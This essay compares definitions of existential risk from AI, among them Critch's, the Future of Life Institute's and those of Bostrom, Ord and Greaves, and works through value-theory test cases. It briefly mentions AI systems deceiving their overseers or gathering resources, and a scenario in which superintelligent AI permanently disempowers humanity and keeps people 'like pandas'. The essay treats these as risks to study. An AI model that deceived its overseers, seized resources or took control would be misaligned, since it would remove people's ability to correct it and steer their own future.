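# AI existential safety: what counts as an existential risk from AI, and why the definition does not require human-level systems

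## What the definition says and where it came from

AI existential safety is the goal of keeping artificial intelligence from endangering humanity on the scale of extinction. The term also names the research field that works towards that goal. In November 2020, Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, defined the aim as keeping AI technology from creating "risks to humanity that are comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. The definition appears in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of advanced AI. In the post, Critch scored ten existing areas of AI research by how much they might help with this aim. He needed a definition for that exercise and meant it to apply only within the post.

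### The wording, part by part

"AI technology" is a mass noun, like "butter", a comparison Critch made in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview that the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast released in 2020, two months before the post. An AI system can be counted, like a strawberry. A developer may correctly conclude that one system is no threat to civilisation, but once other people copy it, modify it and use it for their own purposes, that conclusion about the first copy no longer settles much about the risk from the technology.

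Because "AI technology" is a mass noun, the definition includes harm that no single machine causes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long research agenda that came out six months before the post, also allow that a catastrophe could come from many systems interacting with each other and with people. In a footnote, they consider a system A that builds a system B, which then makes the Earth unlivable for humans, and ask whether A brought that about. They leave the question open, but point out that anyone who claims a system will never bring about such conditions has to answer it first. The answer matters less for Critch's definition, because A and B are both AI technology. The harm doesn't have to be an accident either, and Critch and Krueger's scenarios include developers who release a dangerous system on purpose.

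Defining a class of risks does not mean predicting that any of them will happen. Critch and Krueger say they are not trying to show that an existential catastrophe from AI is likely. Critch explained in the interview that he did not want to split his readers by how probable they thought the danger was, and that someone who put it at 1% could use the work just as well as someone who put it at 30%.

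The definition does not depend on forecasts, and the two figures Critch and Krueger give could be badly wrong without affecting it. The first comes from a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents considered machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that their long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The second is Critch and Krueger's own rough estimate of the chance of natural extinction in the coming century. They use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in *n* trials a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the rule yields 1/102, or just under 1%. Critch and Krueger also judged that the AI of 2020 was too limited,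 in capability and in use, to pose existential risks, but new systems can overturn that judgement without changing what the term means.

Taken strictly, the definition is awkward, because preventing a technology from posing a risk means reducing the probability to zero, which is hardly ever possible. Critch did not mean it so strictly. In the discussion under his post, he wrote of getting existential risk down to tolerable levels, and gave under 3% and under 1% as examples. Neither figure is part of the definition, and people will disagree about what is tolerable. Critch noted in the interview that some people would accept a 1% chance of dying in return for a doubled lifespan, while others would find the bargain frightening.

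The definition concerns risks to humanity as a whole, so a self-driving car crash that kills everyone inside does not count. It is less clear what counts as humanity. Critch and Krueger mention futures in which people replace themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. They do not say whether humanity would be extinct if only the emulations survived, because they suspect that the answer would make little difference to most present-day research. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch also listed great numbers of suffering, sentient AI systems among the outcomes that he wants people to work against. On a plain reading, the definition leaves this out because the harm is to AI systems rather than to humanity.

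The definition uses extinction as a benchmark but also covers other outcomes. "Greater than" includes futures that might be worse than one with nobody in it, such as a future in which living people suffer unending misery. "Comparable to" is looser. In a comment summarizing Critch's post, Rohin Shah paraphrased the full phrase as risks "at least as bad as human extinction". His wording is simpler but slightly stricter, because it excludes an outcome nine-tenths as bad as extinction, which is surely comparable to it.

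The wording is also slightly off, because it compares a risk with an event. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is a risk to humanity, but nobody thinks it is as grave as extinction itself. In a reply to a comment, Critch instead compared risks with risks, defining the class as those with the same moral significance as risks to humanity's existence. But if probability adds to significance, a near-certain disaster of moderate size might outrank a remote chance of extinction, and the class would include many harms that nobody calls existential. It seems best to leave probability aside and compare how bad the outcome would be, if it happened, with how bad human extinction would be.

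The definition uses moral significance as its measure, so the number of deaths or the amount of money involved does not by itself determine whether an outcome qualifies. Critch's example in the interview was a totalitarian regime that lasts forever. Two people could agree on every fact about life under such a regime and still disagree about whether it is as bad as extinction, and the definition contains no theory of value to settle the disagreement.

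### From extinction alone to a wider class

Critch and Krueger limited ARCHES, published at the end of May 2020, to human extinction because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it is worth avoiding. They expected many of the same precautions to work against lesser global catastrophes and invited readers to extend the analysis to those, but they did not want to digress into what counts as a catastrophe. On similar grounds, they set aside the question of what makes AI "beneficial", since people's preferences are ill-defined, change over time and conflict with one another.

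In the Future of Life Institute interview that September, Critch still held to the narrow sense. His host, Lucas Perry, suggested that existential safety also includes building a civilisation that is preferable to others. Critch agreed with the rest of Perry's summary but not with that. He wanted "existential risk" to mean extinction, and he proposed "societal scale risk" for other very large dangers, whether or not they were as bad. He reasoned partly that computer scientists are wary of vague terms but can work with the question of whether humans still exist. He also worried that people working against other disasters, such as permanent totalitarianism, might split into camps over whether those disasters were worse than extinction. He knew that he was disagreeing with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had introduced "existential risk" for a wider class that includes the permanent loss of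 most of humanity's potential.

Two months later Critch adopted the wider class after all. His post describes the new definition as a little more general than the one in ARCHES and fairly consistent with Bostrom's usage. He thought it would last as the term spread, because the link with existence is in the wording.

The comments suggest that Critch was giving way to established usage more than changing his mind. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to do what somebody wants), wrote that without a definition he would take "AI existential safety" to mean reducing the existential risk posed by AI, and asked whether Critch intended some subtle difference. Critch said he did not, but added that if he could rewrite Bostrom's terminology, he would use "existential risk" for a risk to the existence of humanity and "existential-level risk" for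 the wider class. He feared it might be too late to change because Bostrom's sense was already on Wikipedia.

The later definition includes futures in which people survive under conditions as bad as extinction, which the ARCHES definition excluded only because people survive. But disputes about whether a scenario counts, which under ARCHES are mostly about whether anyone survives, can now also be about what makes a future good or bad. Critch had wanted to keep that debate separate.

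The wording then passed into academic writing. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) repeated it almost word for word in the opening paragraph of their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, and credited Critch in their first note. They applied the term, as defined in 2020, retrospectively to Alan Turing's speculations of 1950, I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 and the research institutes of the 2000s. Directly after the definition, they added a forecast that future systems, more capable and more general than present ones, are more likely to create such risks. A hurried reader could easily mistake this forecast for part of the definition and conclude that existential safety is by definition about highly capable, general AI.

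### The Future of Life Institute's definition

The Future of Life Institute wrote its own definition to mark out a kind of research. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example through extinction. It counts two kinds of work as AI existential safety research.

The first is analysis of how AI would most probably cause such a catastrophe and which research would make one less likely. A researcher might propose a set of technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that someone else's set is misguided. This analysis also includes identifying properties of AI systems that raise or lower the risk, and ways to measure them.

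The second is technical research that could help to bring the risk from "highly impactful AI technology" down to extremely low levels. The institute's examples are:

- interpretability and verification, meaning work on what goes on inside a machine-learning system and on checking its behaviour, so far as this helps to tell whether the system could cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations
- objectives that give a system no incentive to deceive its human overseers or to gather large amounts of resources
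- formal theories of advanced AI systems, where they help to predict and head off existential catastrophes
- protection of advanced AI systems against cyberattacks on their integrity
- solutions to the problems that the first sort of research has picked out, and benchmarks that make those problems easier to work on

The institute does not automatically count other work, such as efforts to reduce smaller harms (collisions between autonomous vehicles, or racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending) or to make AI more competent in general (better generative models, for instance). Such work can still qualify if the researcher has a coherent plan for applying it to existential risk.

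The two definitions usually cover the same disasters. The institute compares the outcome with what humanity could have become, and requires the loss to be permanent. Critch compares the outcome with extinction and doesn't require permanence. A disaster that caused four centuries of misery, followed by a complete recovery, would therefore fall outside the institute's definition, but someone who gives great weight to suffering could at least argue that it meets Critch's.

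People who agree about the harm can also disagree about the remedy. Critch gave research on fairness in machine learning 6 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, partly because it gets researchers to think about society as a whole. But the institute lists a standard fairness problem among the things that need a further argument.

The institute's definition is used in research funding. The Future of Life Institute refers applicants to it on the page for its PhD fellowships in AI existential safety, which pay tuition and fees for five years and, at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. The term is also used to assess companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades the safety practices of nine AI companies, and "Existential Safety" is one of the headings. In July 2026, the highest grade under that heading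 was a D+, which two companies received, and six of the nine failed. The grades measure the companies' practices, not the probability of disaster.

### What counts as an AI system

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether the units or their builders cooperate or compete. A single program that makes decisions automatically counts, and a whole society of machines from rival manufacturers can also be viewed as one system. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave the example of all the self-driving cars in the world. He recommended switching between viewing them as one system and as many, since each view brings out different dangers.

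On this usage, a system does not have to be an agent, meaning something that pursues its own goals. Critch and Krueger wanted their arguments to hold also for tools and for arrangements of software that are neither agents nor tools. The drawback is that the term excludes very little. A spam filter is an AI system by this standard, and so is a network of trading algorithms that nobody designed as a whole. Only the size of the harm can therefore distinguish existential safety from the safety of software in general.

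Critch's definition requires harm as grave as human extinction, or nearly so, but it covers any AI technology, with no minimum level of intelligence or generality. The standard of harm and the range of systems can be set independently. ARCHES covered an equally broad range of systems but a narrower range of harms. A definition could also keep Critch's standard of harm and include only machines that outthink people, but then an extinction caused by simpler machines would not count as a failure of AI existential safety.

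## Existential risk in the literature on human extinction

Critch thought his definition was fairly close to Nick Bostrom's use of "existential risk". But Bostrom's wording changed between 2002 and 2013, and other philosophers have since proposed replacements. All of these definitions would cover an asteroid impact that wipes out intelligent life. They differ over events that leave people alive, especially those that leave some chance of recovery.

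### Bostrom's definitions of 2002 and 2013

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would fare). This gave him six categories, with an example for each of the first five:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
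| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom counted as terminal both death and damage that irreversibly cripples its victims, such as a life sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. Existential risk is therefore a wider category than extinction. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Future of Life Institute uses almost the same words about humanity's potential in its definition.

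In this scheme, a global disaster is endurable, however horrible, if humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years.

Bostrom treats probability separately, as a matter of what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the disaster out beforehand.

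Ageing is hard to place on the grid. It kills everyone on Earth, so it seems to belong in the same cell as extinction, even though humanity survives it. Torres (2015) writes in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that this case prompted Bostrom to add future generations to the scale of scope in 2008. Torres finds this change clumsy because it puts spread across space and spread across time on the same scale. A heritable mutation might affect one person at any given moment but a great many over the centuries, so Torres would measure the two kinds of spread separately.

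Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept future generations in the scale and revised the definition. An existential risk now threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided such risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level:

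- human extinction, if humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, if humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or goes on collapsing and recovering forever
- flawed realization, if humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed
- subsequent ruination, if humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently

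Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species. If our descendants changed so much that biologists would no longer classify them as *Homo sapiens*, that would not necessarily be bad. He suggests that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom sets these risks apart because of how large the future could be. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone also ends human history. Bostrom adds that if a billion people can live on Earth at once, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years,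 there is room for at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length.

Parfit's 99% war would be a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on global catastrophic risks, use the term loosely for risks of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Whether the war would also be an existential catastrophe depends on the survivors. It would not be one if they rebuilt within a few centuries, but if nobody ever rebuilt, it would count as permanent stagnation. Convergence Analysis treats existential risks as a narrower set than global catastrophic risks. That is usually right, but a comfortable civilisation that stopped developing would fit Bostrom's 2013 classes of existential risk without any obvious damage to well-being.

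### When some hope of recovery remains

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested definitions of existential risk on two imaginary totalitarian regimes. One uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition does better because it counts the takeover as the catastrophe, since that is when humanity permanently lost its prospects.

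The other regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether its takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it is not, the term excludes the kind of event that people who worry about existential risk want to avoid. If it is, and humanity escapes, a supposedly permanent loss turns out to have been temporary.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential is a matter of degree. They redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover counts even though escape is possible. If the hope of escape later disappears, its loss is another existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value depended on it. If humanity does escape, the takeover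 was still a catastrophe, and they call the escape an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

Five years later, *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) returned to a definition based on potential: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord sorted such catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. His explanation is looser than his definition, because in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery" and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He dates slow disasters, such as extreme climate change, by the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm.

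### Greaves's argument

Greaves (2023) worked through these options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and published it in the philosophy journal *The Monist* the following year.

Greaves begins with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will not support life forever, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it is premature. Second, the boundary of the species has no moral importance in itself. If humans evolved into something else, or gave way to other intelligent and sentient beings, that need not be a loss. Location doesn't matter either, so an empty Earth would be no catastrophe if its former inhabitants flourished on other planets. Greaves therefore revises the candidate to the premature extinction of Earth-originating,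 intelligent, sentient life.

Even this is too narrow for Greaves's purposes. It leaves out a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, a permanent world dictatorship, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. She therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad or worse. Critch's definition has the same structure and depends on the same assumption, that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves points out that not everyone accepts this. Some people give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think that humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better off without us. People who hold such views would need a different benchmark.

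The next choice is whether to judge an event by its actual results or by the results one could have expected. Helping somebody across the road may slightly alter who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If one of those people founded a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe when judged by its actual results. Greaves finds this odd but not absurd, since nobody would conclude that people should stop helping each other across roads.

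Counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as deaths are part of a tsunami, would exclude the good deed. But it would also exclude extinction, because most of what extinction destroys lies in the future. Requiring the harm to be reasonably predictable is another option, but that is already close to judging by expectations, and Greaves thinks it more natural to use expected value directly.

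She gives the idea a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V, given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V, given X])

Here E[V] is expected value, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of it that an event must destroy to qualify. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept is also vague.

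The phrase "given C" is hard to interpret. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and the public, which still hopes for freedom, finds out years later. Expectations then collapse, so if one simply updates on the news, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, although it only revealed what the takeover had done. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means considering what would happen if the public found out while holding fixed everything the discovery would not cause. The discovery does not lock the regime in, so the takeover remains the catastrophe.

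A further question is which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves sees some sense in this, because President Kennedy seems to have been estimating something real when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But an objective probability depends on the level at which one describes the world (physics, psychology, politics), and she sees no obvious way to choose a level. She leans towards using the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

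Greaves tries to make the word "potential" precise in three ways. If it means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys potential, because even after extinction an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. A more realistic example is a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, which leaves the best future possible but still looks like an existential catastrophe. If potential means what one could expect if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes many of the scenarios that worry people, who worry about them because nobody expects humanity to act that well. The third reading is expected value, and Greaves would rather use that term directly.

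Greaves makes one more change to the definition because of an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in unrelieved torture, and everything returns to normal after the year 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in premature extinction. Greaves thinks it may be useful to exclude this case, because the dangers people worry about would lower the value of the whole future. Her preferred definition is therefore an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

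### An event that kills nobody

Suppose a political takeover kills nobody but cuts the chance of a flourishing future from 50% to 5%. Suppose also that a flourishing future is worth 100, immediate extinction is worth 0, and the only alternative to flourishing is lasting misery, also worth 0. The takeover then reduces expected value from 50 to 5, a loss of 90%.

| Definition of an existential catastrophe | Verdict on the takeover when it happens | Verdict if the flourishing future arrives anyway |
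|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No |
| Permanent and drastic loss of potential | Unclear, because a 5% chance remains | No, because the loss was not permanent |
| Loss of potential, perhaps with a remote chance of recovery | Yes, if 5% counts as remote | Unclear |
| Loss of actual value | Nobody can know yet | No |
| Loss of expected value | Yes | Yes, followed by a eucatastrophe |
| Permanent loss of expected value | Yes if α is 50%, narrowly no if it is 90% | The same as before |

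The last row is a narrow "no" because the formula requires a loss greater than α, and a loss of 45 out of 50 is exactly 90%. A footnote in Greaves's paper suggests that a loss is permanent if it lowers the expected value of the future from every later date onwards. The loss in that row did so, judged by the probabilities at the time of the takeover, so on this reading the good future does not change the verdict.

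Judging such a takeover by its results is awkward even if the misery comes. Suppose there are 100 such takeovers, and that a takeover never improves anyone's prospects. In 50 of them the misery would have come anyway, in 45 the takeover causes it, and in 5 humanity still flourishes. So in 50 of the 95 cases that turn out badly, the takeover made no difference to the outcome.

The verdicts also depend on how bad the alternative is. If it is a mediocre future worth 20, expected value falls by 60%, from 60 to 24, which meets a 50% threshold but not a 90% one. If the mediocre future is worth 60, the loss is under a quarter, and the takeover meets neither threshold. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

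In practice they might agree about what to do. Greaves notes that even someone who judges by results can see that preventing such a takeover reduces existential risk. The choice of definition matters more for what one says after a takeover, and for which dangers one thinks are worth studying.

### Objections to "potential"

Torres objects that no fact could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to outgrow their present biology, will take it to mean ever-greater knowledge, productivity and population. An anarcho-primitivist may think humanity would fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Someone else might measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does.

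Cotton-Barratt and Ord would reply that "value" in their definition means whatever we care about, so it favours none of these people. This is fair, but it only moves the disagreement to another word. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help much. People with different values might then agree on which events count as existential catastrophes, but they would still disagree about how bad those events are.

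Torres also thinks "permanent" is too strong, because it excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for billions of years before it recovers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition avoids this problem, since such a long interruption could easily destroy most of the value of the future. Greaves restores the word "permanent", which seems to bring the problem back.

Torres proposes defining existential risks by their effect on the present population or "any future population that we care about". Under this definition, humans evolving into a wiser species would not be a catastrophe, but brilliant descendants murdering them could be one, even if those descendants went on to thrive. These verdicts are sensible, but the definition depends on people's values even more openly than Bostrom's does.

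Other critics think Bostrom's definition is too narrow and too demanding. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that it excludes genocide, mass enslavement and the world wars. Bostrom had written that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter condemns this as callous. It also argues, drawing on Hannah Arendt, that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition, because those who commit it want to remake the human condition permanently.

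Part of this criticism does not apply to Bostrom, who classed genocide as terminal for its victims and wrote that an endurable risk is not thereby acceptable or minor. But he also attached a rule of thumb to his definition, which is that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who followed only that rule would care about a genocide mainly for its effects on the distant future. Bostrom says that there are other moral ends.

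The complaint that the definition is too demanding seems stronger to me than the complaint that it is too narrow.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, ask readers to imagine people who live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom classifies this as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would put the two in the same category. They think the classification reflects a particular outlook that combines transhumanism, an overriding concern for the distant future, and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs.

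Bostrom argues that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so missing the chance of it would, on the face of it, be an enormous loss. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord comparing a civilisation that gives up further progress to parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers immediately, but the child may have lost a great deal.

Cremer and Kemp's objection is stronger against Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, which refer to technological maturity, than against his definition, which refers only to desirable development. Someone who thinks that a fair and sustainable society lasting a billion years would achieve most of what is desirable can accept the definition but reject permanent stagnation as a class of existential risk.

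If existential risk is defined by the loss of expected value, very large estimates of future lives can determine which events count. Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, mostly as digital minds. Even a 1% chance of that many lives has 10³⁴ times the expected value of the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth. If value is added up this way, an event that removed the 1% chance but guaranteed a billion years of peace on Earth would destroy nearly all expected value.

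Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of whether extinction is bad and which societies are good. Similarly, Critch earlier wanted to reserve "existential risk" for extinction alone, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it is sufficient. The drawback is that a permanent dictatorship then needs another name, and showing that it is as serious as extinction requires a value judgement.

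### How Critch's wording differs

Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, while Critch's concerns humanity. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because Ord uses "humanity" in a broader sense. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he singles out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Critch does not specify in his post whether he includes such agents, which matters most if AI systems outlive us.

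Critch also omits "premature". Extinction next year would be far worse than extinction shortly before the universe becomes uninhabitable, so his benchmark makes sense only if he means early extinction.

The two definitions also treat extinction differently. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that is relatively benign on some theories of value. Critch uses the moral significance of extinction to decide what else counts as existential. Someone who thinks extinction would be only mildly bad can therefore use Bostrom's extinction clause unchanged, but under Critch's definition they would have to count many mild harms as existential too.

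Bostrom's definition, like the Future of Life Institute's, requires a permanent loss, so it excludes the case of the sadist, which could meet Critch's definition.

Critch also doesn't say how bad an outcome must be to count as comparable to extinction. Greaves's α could be used to set a threshold, although 50% and 90% would include quite different outcomes. But Critch's definition avoids the puzzle about the takeover that kills nobody. If lasting misery would be as bad as extinction, AI technology that makes it much more likely poses the relevant kind of risk, and nobody has to decide whether the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover.

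## Which outcomes are comparable to human extinction

Whether an outcome is comparable to human extinction depends on how bad extinction is. Judging that requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better or worse than others, and Critch's definition does not specify one.

### Parfit's comparison in numbers

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone shows how much depends on which outcomes we count as comparable to extinction. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit adds that if the whole possible history of civilisation lasted a day, everything so far would fill only a fraction of a second.

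Suppose 8 billion people are alive now and another trillion will live if humanity survives. Suppose also that the survivors of the war that kills 99% of people rebuild, and the trillion future people still live. Each death counts as one life lost, and so does each future life that never happens.

| Outcome | Loss if only present people count | Loss if future lives count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
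| War that kills 99% | 7.92 billion | 7.92 billion |
| War that kills everyone | 8 billion | 1,008 billion |

If only present people count, killing everyone is about 1% worse than killing 99%, because it adds 80 million deaths. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then 99 times the difference between that war and extinction, which fits the ranking that Parfit attributed to most people. If future lives count equally, extinction is about 127 times as bad as the 99% war. With the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom thinks possible on Earth, it is more than a million times as bad.

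Under Critch's definition, people who care less about the distant future will therefore often count more outcomes as existential catastrophes. This is odd, because the idea of existential risk appeals mainly to people who care a great deal about the distant future. Someone who counts only present people should call the war that kills 99% of people comparable to extinction, because it is 99% as bad, and might say the same of a pandemic that killed half the world. But if they counted future lives equally, they would find the war less than 1% as bad as extinction and leave it out.

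### Views on which extinction is less bad

Totalism, the view that an outcome is as good as the total lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, would be expected to count future lives equally. Even for a totalist, extinction is a great loss only if those future lives would have been good.

Other theories of value give future lives less weight. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On a simple version, never being born is not bad for anyone, so extinction is bad only for the people who die. Greaves says only that more complicated versions have less clear implications for extinction than totalism does.

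Greaves expects that even people who think extinction would hardly be bad will want a concept of existential catastrophe, since many of them would still regard a permanent dictatorship as one. They need a different benchmark, though. For example, someone whose doubts about extinction's badness come from the harm humans do to animals could set aside the benefit to animals and measure only the value of the human lives that extinction would cut off.

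People can also think extinction terrible without adding up welfare. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope of a more just society. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would end the project, whether or not anyone missed it. Someone who agrees with Adams might consider a future of contented people with no science or politics much closer to extinction in badness than a totalist would.

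A different complication is that value may have an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a family of views on which total wellbeing makes the world better, but by less and less as the total grows:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one individual's wellbeing, and f is a function that always increases but never exceeds a limit, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). If 100 billion good lives give the world a value of tanh(1), or 76% of the maximum, then 500 billion give it tanh(5), or 99.99%. Losing half of a future population of one trillion would then barely reduce the world's value. If value has no such limit, the same loss is about half as bad as extinction.

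### Six test cases

The simplest case is a disaster that kills 99% of people but is followed by a complete recovery. The extinction-only definition in ARCHES excludes it. Bostrom's definition also excludes it, because humanity keeps its potential. Under Critch's definition, it counts if only present people matter, but not if future lives matter equally.

Nobody would know at the time whether humanity would recover. On the figures above, if there is a 10% chance that the survivors soon die out, the expected loss is about 108 billion lives, or 11% of the loss from extinction. The expected loss reaches half the loss from extinction only when the chance of dying out is almost 50%. Bostrom thinks one would need to explain why recovery should fail, and one possibility is that earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that are easiest to reach. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk)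 terminology has biasing assumptions*, found writers using "recovery" for anything from restarting industry to building a space programme that could settle other worlds.

How bad permanent worldwide tyranny is compared with extinction depends less on how one counts future people. If the life people would otherwise have had is worth 1, a life only just worth living is worth 0, and life under the regime is worth *q*, then tyranny with the same population is 1 − *q* times as bad as extinction. That holds whether one counts 8 billion people or 1,008 billion, because both losses grow in proportion to the number of people counted. At *q* = 0.6, the regime is 40% as bad as extinction, and at *q* = 0.1, it is 90% as bad. If *q* is negative, the regime is worse than extinction.

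Under Critch's definition, then, whether a tyranny is comparable to extinction depends on how people live under it. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an unremovable dictator might want anything from the best possible society to the worst, so permanence alone doesn't settle the question. Bostrom's definition also includes a fairly mild regime if it permanently blocks technological progress, however well its subjects live. The extinction-only definition excludes every tyranny that leaves people alive.

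A harder case is comfortable disempowerment, in which AI systems run the world and people live long, healthy lives but can never take back control. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes a case in which a superintelligent AI conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas, while the future as a whole has almost no value, and classes this as an existential catastrophe. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) also lists permanent disempowerment beside extinction as a failure of humanity to "survive". Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that failure to survive, in this sense, includes anything that soon locks in a future of nearly zero value.

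The people in the reserve might disagree that their future has nearly zero value. If their lives are 90% as good as they would otherwise have been, they have lost only a tenth of what extinction would take from them. Their situation is nearly as bad as extinction only if self-government matters enormously in itself, or if humanity would otherwise have filled other star systems with good lives. Arepo objects to the second argument much as Cremer and Kemp do, and adds that nobody alive would recognise such a catastrophe.

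Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which appears to include AI systems. If those systems built a wonderful civilisation, "humanity" in Bostrom's sense might fulfil its potential while actual humans lived in the reserve. But Bostrom also argues that we don't yet know which futures are best, so we have good reason to preserve our ability to learn what is valuable and to steer towards it. People who have permanently lost control no longer have that ability to steer, so they can't correct mistakes, including those made by benevolent AI systems.

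The choice of axiology matters a great deal when comparing extinction with a future of vast, lasting suffering. Suppose everyone, present and future, has a life slightly worse than not existing, with *q* at −0.1. For a totalist, this is 1.1 times as bad as extinction. For someone who counts the misery of future people but sees no loss when happy people are never born, extinction is a loss of 8 billion lives, while the miserable future is equivalent to a loss of nearly 109 billion, making it almost 14 times as bad.

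Critch's definition therefore includes such a future if humans are the ones who suffer, and Bostrom's includes it if the misery is permanent and leaves little of value. The two definitions may classify a future differently if most people flourish but a minority suffers terribly forever. A totalist could call that future good, while someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could think it worse than extinction. Arepo warns that anyone who held an extreme version of the second view would have to condemn even a universe of happy people who occasionally feel sad about their ancestors.

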